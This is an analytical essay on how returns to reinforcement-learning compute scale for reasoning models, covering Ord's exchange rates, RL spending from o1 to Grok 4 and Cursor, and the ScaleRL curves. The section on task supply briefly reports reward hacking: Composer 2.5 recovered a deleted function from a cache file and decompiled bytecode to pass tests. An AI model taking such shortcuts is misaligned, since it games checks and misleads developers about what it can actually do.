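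The multiplier of 10 for a thousandfold increase in RL compute equals Ho and Berg's central estimate for o1 over GPT-4o, and the o3 chart follows o1 over an increase of that size. The match is partly luck, since their estimate also includes the gain from longer answers and from any RL before the chart's first point. The two approaches disagree about what comes after o1. On Ord's numbers, the multiplier had grown to about 22 by o3 and would reach 46 after another tenfold increase in RL compute.

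An exponent of one third means RL makes the overall curve slightly steeper. If RL takes a fixed share of the budget, each tenfold increase in the budget adds a third more points than pretraining alone would.

The same slopes imply that a fixed training budget gives the highest score when P/R = a/b, so a developer would spend three times as much on pretraining as on RL. In February 2026, Ord suggested a split of perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference, exactly the proportions of his three slopes (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He expected pretraining's share to fall as developers run out of good text. The rule also assumes that pretraining and RL improve the same skills, so a developer who wants a skill that only RL can teach has reason to spend more on RL than the slopes suggest.

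### How much a model can learn from a pass or a fail

Ord thinks these poor returns fit a basic weakness of RL on verifiable rewards, which gives the model very little information for the compute it uses. He argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 distinct tokens, so it can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can guess most tokens from the context.

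In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and then learns whether it was right. This provides at most 1 bit of information, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, the average is less than half a bit. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable answer length for the period of o1, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on AIME problems. This gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token he uses for pretraining. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million output tokens per attempt, which makes the ratio about 3 million.

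Ord adds that these figures are upper limits and do not measure what a model learns. A developer could also give partial credit, which would carry more than one bit, and much pretraining text is of little use.

A more serious problem with using this argument to explain the exchange rate is that a fixed handicap can't change a slope. If RL needs 30,000 times more compute for the same information, then log10(R) becomes log10(R) − 4.5, which moves the RL curve sideways by 4.5 orders of magnitude without changing its steepness. The curve gets shallower only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling as the run gets bigger. Ord has accepted this correction.

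Longer answers would have that effect. By Ord's reading of DeepSeek's data, R1-Zero's average answer grew roughly linearly, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute gives only 10 times more steps. If each tenfold increase in steps also adds as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, RL would have an exchange rate of 2 with pretraining. That would explain a good part of Ord's rate of 3, and developers could reduce the effect by controlling answer length. One critic also expects better and more plentiful training tasks to help, and guesses a long-run rate of 1.5 to 2.

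Counting bits also gives a wrong prediction of how quickly RL learns. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and that strong gains can appear within ten. Pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten steps. If information per token determined learning speed, a model would learn faster by imitating its own successful answers token by token than by RL, but in practice imitation works less well.

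The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the information from RL is more relevant. Pretraining gives the model a lot of information, but most of it concerns which word comes next and has little to do with solving the task, while the single bit from RL is entirely about the task. RL still has too few bits to make large changes, so it can improve a skill the pretrained model nearly has but can't teach language from scratch. This is why developers increasingly do "mid-training", which is pretraining on examples of the behaviour they want to improve with RL. On this account, the return to RL compute depends on how close the starting model already is to having the skill, so an exchange rate from o1 and o3 need not hold for a better-prepared model.

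Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's gains more than their depth, so a model can become very good at what developers train it on without improving much at anything else. If so, AIME results overstate how much RL improves general ability, because competition maths is very close to what OpenAI was training on, and an exchange rate for general ability would be worse than 3.

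### Better algorithms and steeper slopes

The most detailed reply was Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, published in February 2026. Epoch AI agreed that extra inference is often a more efficient way to improve scores than extra RL, on tasks that a model can solve by thinking longer, but it questioned the size of the gap. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, Ord was reading slopes off a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The labelled version of the o1 chart resolves the first objection for relative compute, but the other two remain.

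Epoch AI also expected the slope to have improved. In experiments on ScaleRL, an RL recipe from a study of scaling laws, the slope was more than twice that of an older method on comparable tests, though these experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute in 2024, when RL was a small part of the total cost. Developers have since had reason to look for better methods and have probably found some. Epoch AI expects much of the improvement to come from better and more varied training tasks.

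A change in the slope, b, would affect Ord's estimate far more than a change in the compute needed for each RL step. If a better recipe halved the compute per step, Ord's million would become 500,000. But if it doubled b, the exchange rate with inference would fall from 2 to 1 and the rate with pretraining from 3 to 1.5. A hundredfold increase in pretraining would then be worth 1,000 times more RL compute instead of 1,000,000. Epoch AI has no measurement showing such a change in slope at the scale of o3 or beyond, so its argument gives a reason to doubt the million but doesn't provide a replacement estimate.

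Extending the original curve can't settle this, because AIME scores have almost no room left to rise. When OpenAI launched o3, it scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter, and o4-mini scored 99.5%. Developers have also put much of their effort since then into applying RL to new subjects, and a curve on one maths exam can't measure progress in those.

### Tasks that extra inference can't reach

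Ord's exchange rate compares two ways of improving a score that both still work. An author of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, objected that extra inference stops working on harder tasks. The example uses a plot by METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, of time horizon against the number of tokens a model may use. Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4o levels off at about 10 minutes however many tokens it gets, while GPT-5 reaches more than two hours. The two models cost roughly the same on a 10-minute task, but no practical amount of extra inference lets GPT-4o match GPT-5 on a two-hour task.

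So the exchange rate depends on the difficulty of the task. Where a tenfold increase in inference adds 30 points and a tenfold increase in RL adds about 15, the rate is 2. Where extra inference adds nothing, any gain from RL makes the rate zero. The comparison doesn't isolate RL, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in other ways too. But Epoch AI also argues that RL lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and it gives many of METR's tasks as examples.

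Ord accepts that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but users pay for that reasoning every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost soon falls. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much.

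That reply is about how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. The height at which the inference curve levels off matters more for forecasting what the best models will be able to do, and Ord's charts don't show how that height grows with RL compute. If it rises steadily, an exchange rate taken from the middle of the AIME curve understates the benefit of RL on the tasks developers care about most.

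### Ord's later estimates

Ord softened his conclusions somewhat in a November revision of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*. The original suggested that AI companies "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, which he changed to "may be losing". He had also expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL, but now allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more.

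In the February 2026 discussion, he wrote that RL could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, a point that xAI's Grok 4 had apparently already reached, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also accepted that a new kind of scaling might take over when the current ones run out, making the long-run trend a series of stacked S-curves. He forecast that scaling would matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020.

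The value of those two tenfold increases depends on the slope, which is disputed. At Ord's exponent of one third, 100 times more RL compute is equivalent to about 4.6 times more pretraining compute. If better algorithms have doubled the slope, it is equivalent to about 22 times more.

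## The growth of RL spending from o1 to Grok 4

Ord's view that cheap RL scaling is ending depends partly on how much developers already spend on RL. A tenfold increase in RL spending adds little to the total cost when RL is a small part of it, but a lot when RL is most of it. Returns per dollar can therefore fall even if returns to RL compute do not fall.

### How the accounting bends a straight line

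Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute fixed and raises RL compute from 1% of it to 10%, 100% and 1,000%, and each tenfold increase adds the same gain, g. Total compute then grows from 1.01 times pretraining compute to 1.1, 2 and 11 times. The last column shows g divided by the growth in total compute at each step, measured in orders of magnitude.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Gain | Increase in total compute | Gain per tenfold increase in total compute |
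|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | g | 1.09x | about 27g |
| 10% to 100% | g | 1.82x | 3.9g |
| 100% to 1,000% | g | 5.5x | 1.35g |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | g | 9.2x | 1.04g |

In the second row, for example, total compute rises 1.82-fold, or 0.26 of an order of magnitude, so the score rises at a rate of g/0.26, or about 3.9g, per tenfold increase in total compute. A plot of score against total compute therefore starts almost vertical and then bends over, even if RL isn't saturating. Its slope settles at g per tenfold increase, whereas it falls to zero if RL does saturate. Plotting the same scores against RL compute alone distinguishes the two cases much sooner, because the plot is a straight line if RL isn't saturating.

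Progress per year slows in the same way. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. At that pace, RL compute grows a thousandfold in a year and adds 3g, where g is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows 4x a year, or 0.6 of an order of magnitude, RL adds 0.6g. At Ord's exchange rate of 3, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 3g, so pretraining that grows 4x a year adds 1.8g both before and after the change. The total yearly gain therefore halves from 4.8g to 2.4g.

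The table also includes the cost of pretraining at every step, but developers sometimes reuse a pretrained model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's pretrained model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. A company that does this pays only for the new RL, so each step costs ten times the last from the beginning. The steep early stretch appears only when the full cost of training a model is counted.

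### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how soon growth in RL compute would have to slow. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used for RL, so Epoch AI looked at models with more public detail.

Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. That is about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model, much more than the 3.75% that Wolfe quotes. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero give 5.3 million answers. At an average of about 5,000 tokens each, which fits Ord's reading of the data, that is only about 27 billion tokens. R1 went through further RL after the R1-Zero experiment, but the lower estimate looks more plausible.

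Two other models had used far less compute for RL. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours on its H100 AI chips for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the Meta model it started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated only about 460 million tokens during RL, which took under 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Both had good benchmark scores, and Nvidia's model roughly matched o1. But before the RL stage, Nvidia's model had been trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's to imitate reasoning written by o3-mini. Part of the RL behind their scores was therefore done by DeepSeek and OpenAI, and these figures don't include it.

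The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI concluded that RL for o1, and most likely o3, used less compute than those runs, but probably not many orders of magnitude less. It forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, RL would reach the scale of those runs "perhaps within a year". RL compute would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

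The forecast's timing can be reproduced by starting from R1's 6 × 10^23 operations, 2.2 orders of magnitude below the 10^26 of the largest runs. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains 0.25 orders of magnitude a month while the largest runs gain 0.05, so the gap closes in about 11 months. Starting from the lower estimate for R1 adds only about four months, so the forecast depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on the starting point. Epoch AI based that rate on one tenfold step, from o1 to o3.

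### Grok 4

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". A chart at the launch showed that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining, as xAI's chart indicated, then Grok 4 matches the second row of the table, where RL goes from 10% to 100% of pretraining and the total rises 1.82-fold. Musk said at the launch that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to R&D World. That fits the chart only if he meant RL alone. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also claimed that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. If he was right and rivals' pretraining runs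 were of similar size, they used about a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But Ba had no obvious way to know his competitors' numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that these figures rest on vague statements from xAI. If RL took half of those hours, it used nearly 900 times as much compute as Nvidia used for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, enough to occupy xAI's whole cluster for about 26 days. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would bring the cost of RL to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $2.7 billion.

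RL that is "level with pretraining" in GPU time also does fewer operations, because GPUs do less useful arithmetic per hour during RL. For Thomson 1, a model released in August 2026, *Thomson* (2026) estimates that GPUs ran at 85% of capacity in continued pretraining (further pretraining of an existing model on new text) and at 35% and 56% in the two RL stages. These estimates come from a smaller model and have wide error bars. At those rates, RL that takes as much GPU time as pretraining does only about 40% to 65% as many operations.

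xAI reported smooth gains throughout the run. It had also made training six times more compute-efficient and collected checkable tasks in many fields beyond maths and code, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Nor did the extra RL put Grok 4 clearly ahead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

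### RL's share in 2026

The clearest recent figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models on top of pretrained ones. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as before and used more compute after pretraining than had gone into pretraining, according to Digital Applied. Composer 2 followed in March 2026, built on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale RL. A Cursor executive called this a "4× scale-up", which Synopticon Research points out could mean that Cursor added either three or four times the base model's compute.

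For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). That is 5.7 times the base model's compute. The figures for both models are upper limits for RL because they include continued pretraining.

The next table combines these figures with the earlier arithmetic. The last column shows how many times larger total training compute would be if the developer increased RL compute tenfold again and kept pretraining compute the same.

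| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of the next tenfold RL increase on total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | under 1.001x |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | under 1.09x |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4% to 20% | 1.3x to 2.5x |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 100% | 5.5x |
| Composer 2 (2026) | up to 300% or 400% | up to about 8x |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | up to 570% | up to 8.7x |

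Cursor pays for only part of these totals, since Moonshot paid for the original pretraining. When a company builds on another developer's base model, RL can be a very large or very small share of its own compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) reports that RL took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (September 2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for RL and 327 for all the other training its developers added, which puts RL at 84%. Both exclude the base model's pretraining. RL for Thomson 1 took about 2 × 10^23 operations, counting the GPUs that ran a second model to score its answers. That is somewhat more than Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL used a year earlier and a tiny fraction of what Grok 4's used.

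Anthropic has not disclosed how much of its training compute goes to RL, but in December 2026 it said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind frontier models, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

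Anthropic's disclosure undercuts the other half of Epoch AI's forecast. If the largest runs had kept growing 4x a year from 10^26 operations in May 2025, they would have reached about 9 × 10^26 by December 2026. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, though some were among the most capable models available. At the prices Epoch AI used, 10^26 operations cost about $200 million, so these models also cost far less than the billions of dollars that Amodei expected companies to spend on the RL stage alone. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress.

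The convergence that Epoch AI forecast has happened at xAI, earlier than predicted, and at Cursor. It is unclear whether it has happened at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In February 2026, Ord estimated that it was still about one tenfold increase away. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining has since improved much faster than before. If that took more compute, RL's share may have fallen.

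### The supply of tasks

Developers who can afford ten times more RL compute also need enough tasks to use it on. The compute for an RL run is the number of tasks times the compute per task, and a developer can't raise the compute per task indefinitely, because a model stops learning from a task once it always solves it.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that sell RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. The company Mechanize estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so the most expensive of these tasks cost almost as much to make as the compute. An environment that replicates an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and one that replicates a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000, but a single replica may support hundreds of tasks.

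Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and the compute to train on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026 is about $19 billion. Leading companies can therefore afford a lot of tasks. According to the people Barber and Denain interviewed, quality control holds them back, because someone has to manage the experts who write the tasks and check that a model can't get the reward by cheating.

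A good task is also useful for only part of a training run. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A run therefore needs tasks at many levels of difficulty, so that harder ones become learnable as the model improves and easier ones are dropped.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's model began to solve most of its training problems, so the team selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In some of them, an AI agent deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer 2.5 had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model found shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled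 Java bytecode to reconstruct software its code was supposed to use.

A small number of tasks can also require a lot of compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes a stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen model that used fewer than 4,000 questions with known answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and many trial answers, and the compute used for this may not appear in the total for the final run. Patel and Kourabi also note that longer tasks slow down every step of training, since the model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them.

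Unlike the accounting, a shortage of tasks would flatten the curve even on a plot against RL compute. If RL compute grows tenfold while the tasks stay the same, the gain falls below g. More and better tasks would fix this, so a run that levels off on a fixed set of problems shows the limit of that set and not necessarily of RL. Cursor's experience suggests that developers can extend the supply with synthetic tasks, though preventing cheating then takes more work.

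### The cost of experiments

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI puts their share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers need them to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to a large pretraining run.

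Counting experiments changes the estimated cost of scaling RL, and the direction depends on whether spending on them grows with RL. When final training is 9.6% of compute spending, each dollar of it comes with about $9.40 of other compute. If that other spending stays fixed at 9.4 times the cost of pretraining, raising RL from 10% to 100% of pretraining increases the total cost by only 9%, and raising it from 100% to 1,000% multiplies the total by 1.8 instead of 5.5. Each row of the first table moves down by about one place, so developers get one more cheap tenfold increase before returns per dollar flatten.

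If larger RL runs need proportionally larger experiments, that extra room disappears. Epoch AI raised this possibility in May 2025, because developers may have to run many trials in parallel to find which problems and reward methods work. Failed runs also use compute. The CantoneseLLM v2 developers used 775 GPU-hours on failed RL attempts, on top of 1,697 for the successful runs. The published figures for the Indic model exclude tests, discarded runs and retries.

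In either case, once RL takes up a large part of the budget, its compute can't grow faster than the budget for long. OpenAI's projected $19 billion for 2026 is about double its 2025 figure. If RL kept a fixed share of a budget that doubled every year, and compute prices stayed the same, the next tenfold increase in RL compute would take more than three years. If compute instead grew 4x a year, as Epoch AI assumed, it would take about 20 months, compared with four months for the step from o1 to o3.

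## The ScaleRL study and the shape of the RL curve

To measure how much additional RL compute improves a model, researchers need long RL runs on a known model, with the score plotted against RL compute alone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025) was the first large study of this kind. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and is usually called ScaleRL, after the training recipe it proposes. Scores in the stable runs followed an S-curve towards a ceiling. AI companies have since reported straight lines instead, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

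### An S-curve with three parameters

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL fits the formula

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited RL compute. Cmid is the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness, so a run with a larger B climbs from near R0 to near A over a smaller range of compute.

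For the largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, the estimates are a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. The table applies these values to a model that starts at an illustrative 25%.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Points gained in the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 36.0% | |
| 12,500 | 47.0% | 11.0 |
| 25,000 | 56.7% | 9.7 |
| 50,000 | 61.7% | 5.0 |
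| 100,000 | 63.6% | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 64.5% | |

Far above the midpoint, the formula reduces to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This has the same form as the pretraining law with a floor, except that the curve rises toward a ceiling and the exponent is much larger. Ten times more compute cuts the remaining distance to the ceiling by 98%, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' law it cuts the loss by 11%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since Kaplan's fit has no floor, but the difference is large enough to matter in practice. Pretraining keeps yielding small improvements over many orders of magnitude of compute, while an RL run like this one has almost nothing left to gain after ten times the compute at its midpoint.

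The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises fast and almost linearly. The S-curve's slow start therefore comes mostly from the formula, and the evidence covers the climb and the flattening.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time and compared the fitted curves. Some changes raised the ceiling. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO, a popular formula for updating the model, with the newer GSPO or CISPO also raised it substantially. Other changes mainly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. The most important of these was PipelineRL, which reduces idle time by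 having the answer-generating GPUs work continuously and receive each new version of the model as soon as it is ready.

This sorting is not consistent across the paper. The abstract lists the choice of asynchronous method and the selection of problems as affecting speed, but an appendix attributes a higher ceiling to PipelineRL, and the main text attributes one to a rule that drops problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

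A second set of experiments makes the ceilings look less sensitive to the method. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, undid them one at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions reached the same ceiling to within two percentage points, the margin of error the team had estimated from three identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The first set of comparisons probably showed larger differences because it started from an unstable method, which broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. Some of the low "ceilings" in that set probably came from runs that were close to failing.

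With a stable recipe, the ceiling moved when the developers changed what they were scaling:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The larger model, from Meta, overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. This is direct evidence that the ceiling depends on the pretrained model, but two models that also differ in design aren't enough to determine how fast the ceiling rises with pretraining compute.

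### Why a higher ceiling is not a multiplier

Compute appears in the formula only in the ratio Cmid/C, so halving Cmid has the same effect as doubling C, whatever C is. A change that lowers only the midpoint is therefore a compute multiplier on RL. Raising B makes the curve steeper, and the value of that depends on how much compute the developer uses. A change in A has no fixed equivalent in compute.

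In the table, longer answers raise both the ceiling and the midpoint. If both versions of the model start at 25%, reading the two curves backwards gives the compute each version needs for a given pass rate. Dividing one compute figure by the other gives the multiplier for longer answers.

| Target pass rate | Standard answers (GPU-hours) | Longer answers (GPU-hours) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
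| 50% | 3,900 | 15,000 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 16,200 | 33,400 | 0.49 |
| 60.9% | 54,400 | 38,100 | 1.4 |
| 62% | never | 46,900 | none |

A developer who compared the two at 5,000 GPU-hours would reject longer answers as four times less efficient, even though reaching 62% requires them. The exact crossing point is uncertain, because the ceilings differ by only 3.5 points and each has an error of about two points. But any two curves with different ceilings have this pattern, and the efficiency multiplier grows without limit as the target approaches the lower ceiling. Part of the higher ceiling also comes from using more compute at inference.

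### How well early data predicted longer runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and its extension closely matched the rest. The match was also close for the larger model, where they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, and for the stable smaller runs, where they fitted 8,000 and predicted 16,000.

These tests are easier than they sound, because the fitted parameters imply that the three kinds of run had already made 93%, 90% and 90% of their possible gain when the prediction began. In the illustrative table, the second half of the longest run adds only 1.9 points, so a forecast of no further progress would have been nearly as accurate.

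Choosing the S-curve mattered more. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the same run with a power law with a ceiling, the usual form in pretraining research. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run did level off near 65%. The power law found the right ceiling only when fitted to data from the flat part of the curve, so it can't predict the ceiling before someone pays for the run.

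Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes the formula as a tool for comparing training methods on a given model. Developers use pretraining laws to choose the size and shape of a run they can afford only once, whereas a ScaleRL curve helps them decide which RL method to keep running. The essay adds that accuracy on problems similar to the training problems is a far more bounded measure than text prediction, and that the study doesn't cover different training data or the choice of starting model.

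The data matter because extra compute in ScaleRL meant more passes through the same problems, at least seven in the longest run. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that a run should level off when both the starting model and the problems stay fixed. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying how many attempts the model makes at each problem per step. Runs with few attempts improved quickly and then levelled off, while those with more kept improving for longer, so the best number of attempts rose with the compute budget. This held only up to a point. On the easier problems, 512 attempts did as well as 2,048. A single run can therefore level off because of its settings, before the best result across all settings does.

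### Model size and the power law

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, approached the problem from the other side, by varying the size of the model. They applied RL to 63 models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 maths problems. Their measure is the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. It follows

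log L = −k·log C + E

where C is RL compute, and k and E depend on the size of the model. This is a power law, L ∝ C^(−k), and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Suppose that k is 0.1 and the model gets half the problems wrong. Three successive tenfold increases in compute then cut the error rate to about 40%, 32% and 25%. Each one gains fewer points than the last, but the only ceiling is 100%.

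Tan and colleagues found that k grows with the number of parameters N and then levels off:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the highest efficiency a model can reach, and N0 is the size at which it reaches half of that. A model three times as large as N0 reaches 75% of the maximum, and one nine times as large reaches 90%. Beyond 32 billion parameters, k grows much more slowly. Early on, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute, because a smaller model can take more training steps with the same compute. The slower growth in k limits the benefit of a bigger model, but it doesn't mean that the returns to RL compute level off.

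The formula predicted the largest model's efficiency well from fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the rest of a run from fits to its early steps. The same law held for Meta's Llama 3 models. A similar law holds with the number of training problems in place of compute. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating them 100 times did. This makes repetition alone a less likely cause of the flattening in ScaleRL.

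Tan and colleagues' runs were small, though, using between about 10^16 and 10^20 operations. Even the largest used thousands of times less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Performance was still climbing fast in this range, so the measurements can't rule out a ceiling with more compute.

### Straight lines from the companies

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), a model announcement, gives one of the clearest reports of log-linear returns from a leading developer. Its charts show pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) on the training problems rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on problems the model had not seen rose smoothly.

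Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) described "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" on competition maths, competitive programming and software tasks. Other groups, including one that trained models to play chess, have also fitted straight lines, and OpenAI's o1 chart looks similar.

An S-curve plotted against the logarithm of compute is almost straight in the middle. Between 20% and 80% of the possible gain, the best straight line is never more than about 1.1% of the total gain away from the curve. For a run that can gain 40 points, that is less than half a point, well inside the two-point error of the ScaleRL ceilings. Nobody can tell the two shapes apart from data in that range, so a straight line there is no evidence against a ceiling.

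The length of the straight stretch is more informative. With a steepness of 1.70, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its gain with only about five times more compute. For the curve to stay nearly straight over a hundredfold increase in compute, the steepness would have to be about 0.6, and over a ten-thousandfold increase, about 0.3. The ScaleRL values range from 1.1 to 2.4, so a line that continues for several orders of magnitude is unlikely to be the middle of one run. The developers more probably raised the ceiling as they went.

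Microsoft AI's report describes how the team changed its setup during RL training. The team raised the maximum answer length in five stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It drew on more than 5 million problems and trained only on those the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. When a better pretrained model became available, the team trained it to imitate answers from the previous RL run and continued from there. It used the same method to recover when runs collapsed. The resulting curve shows the progress of the whole development effort, just as Jones's best results in Hex kept rising while each network reached a plateau. It may be more useful for predicting what companies will achieve, but it doesn't measure the returns to RL compute with everything else fixed.

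Epoch AI's argument that better algorithms have steepened the RL curve calls for similar caution, because it relies on the ScaleRL experiments. At the midpoint of the longest ScaleRL run, assuming the illustrative starting value of 25%, the slope is about 39 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than double the slope Ord reads from the o1 chart. But the curve is that steep for less than one order of magnitude, while Ord's line spans four.

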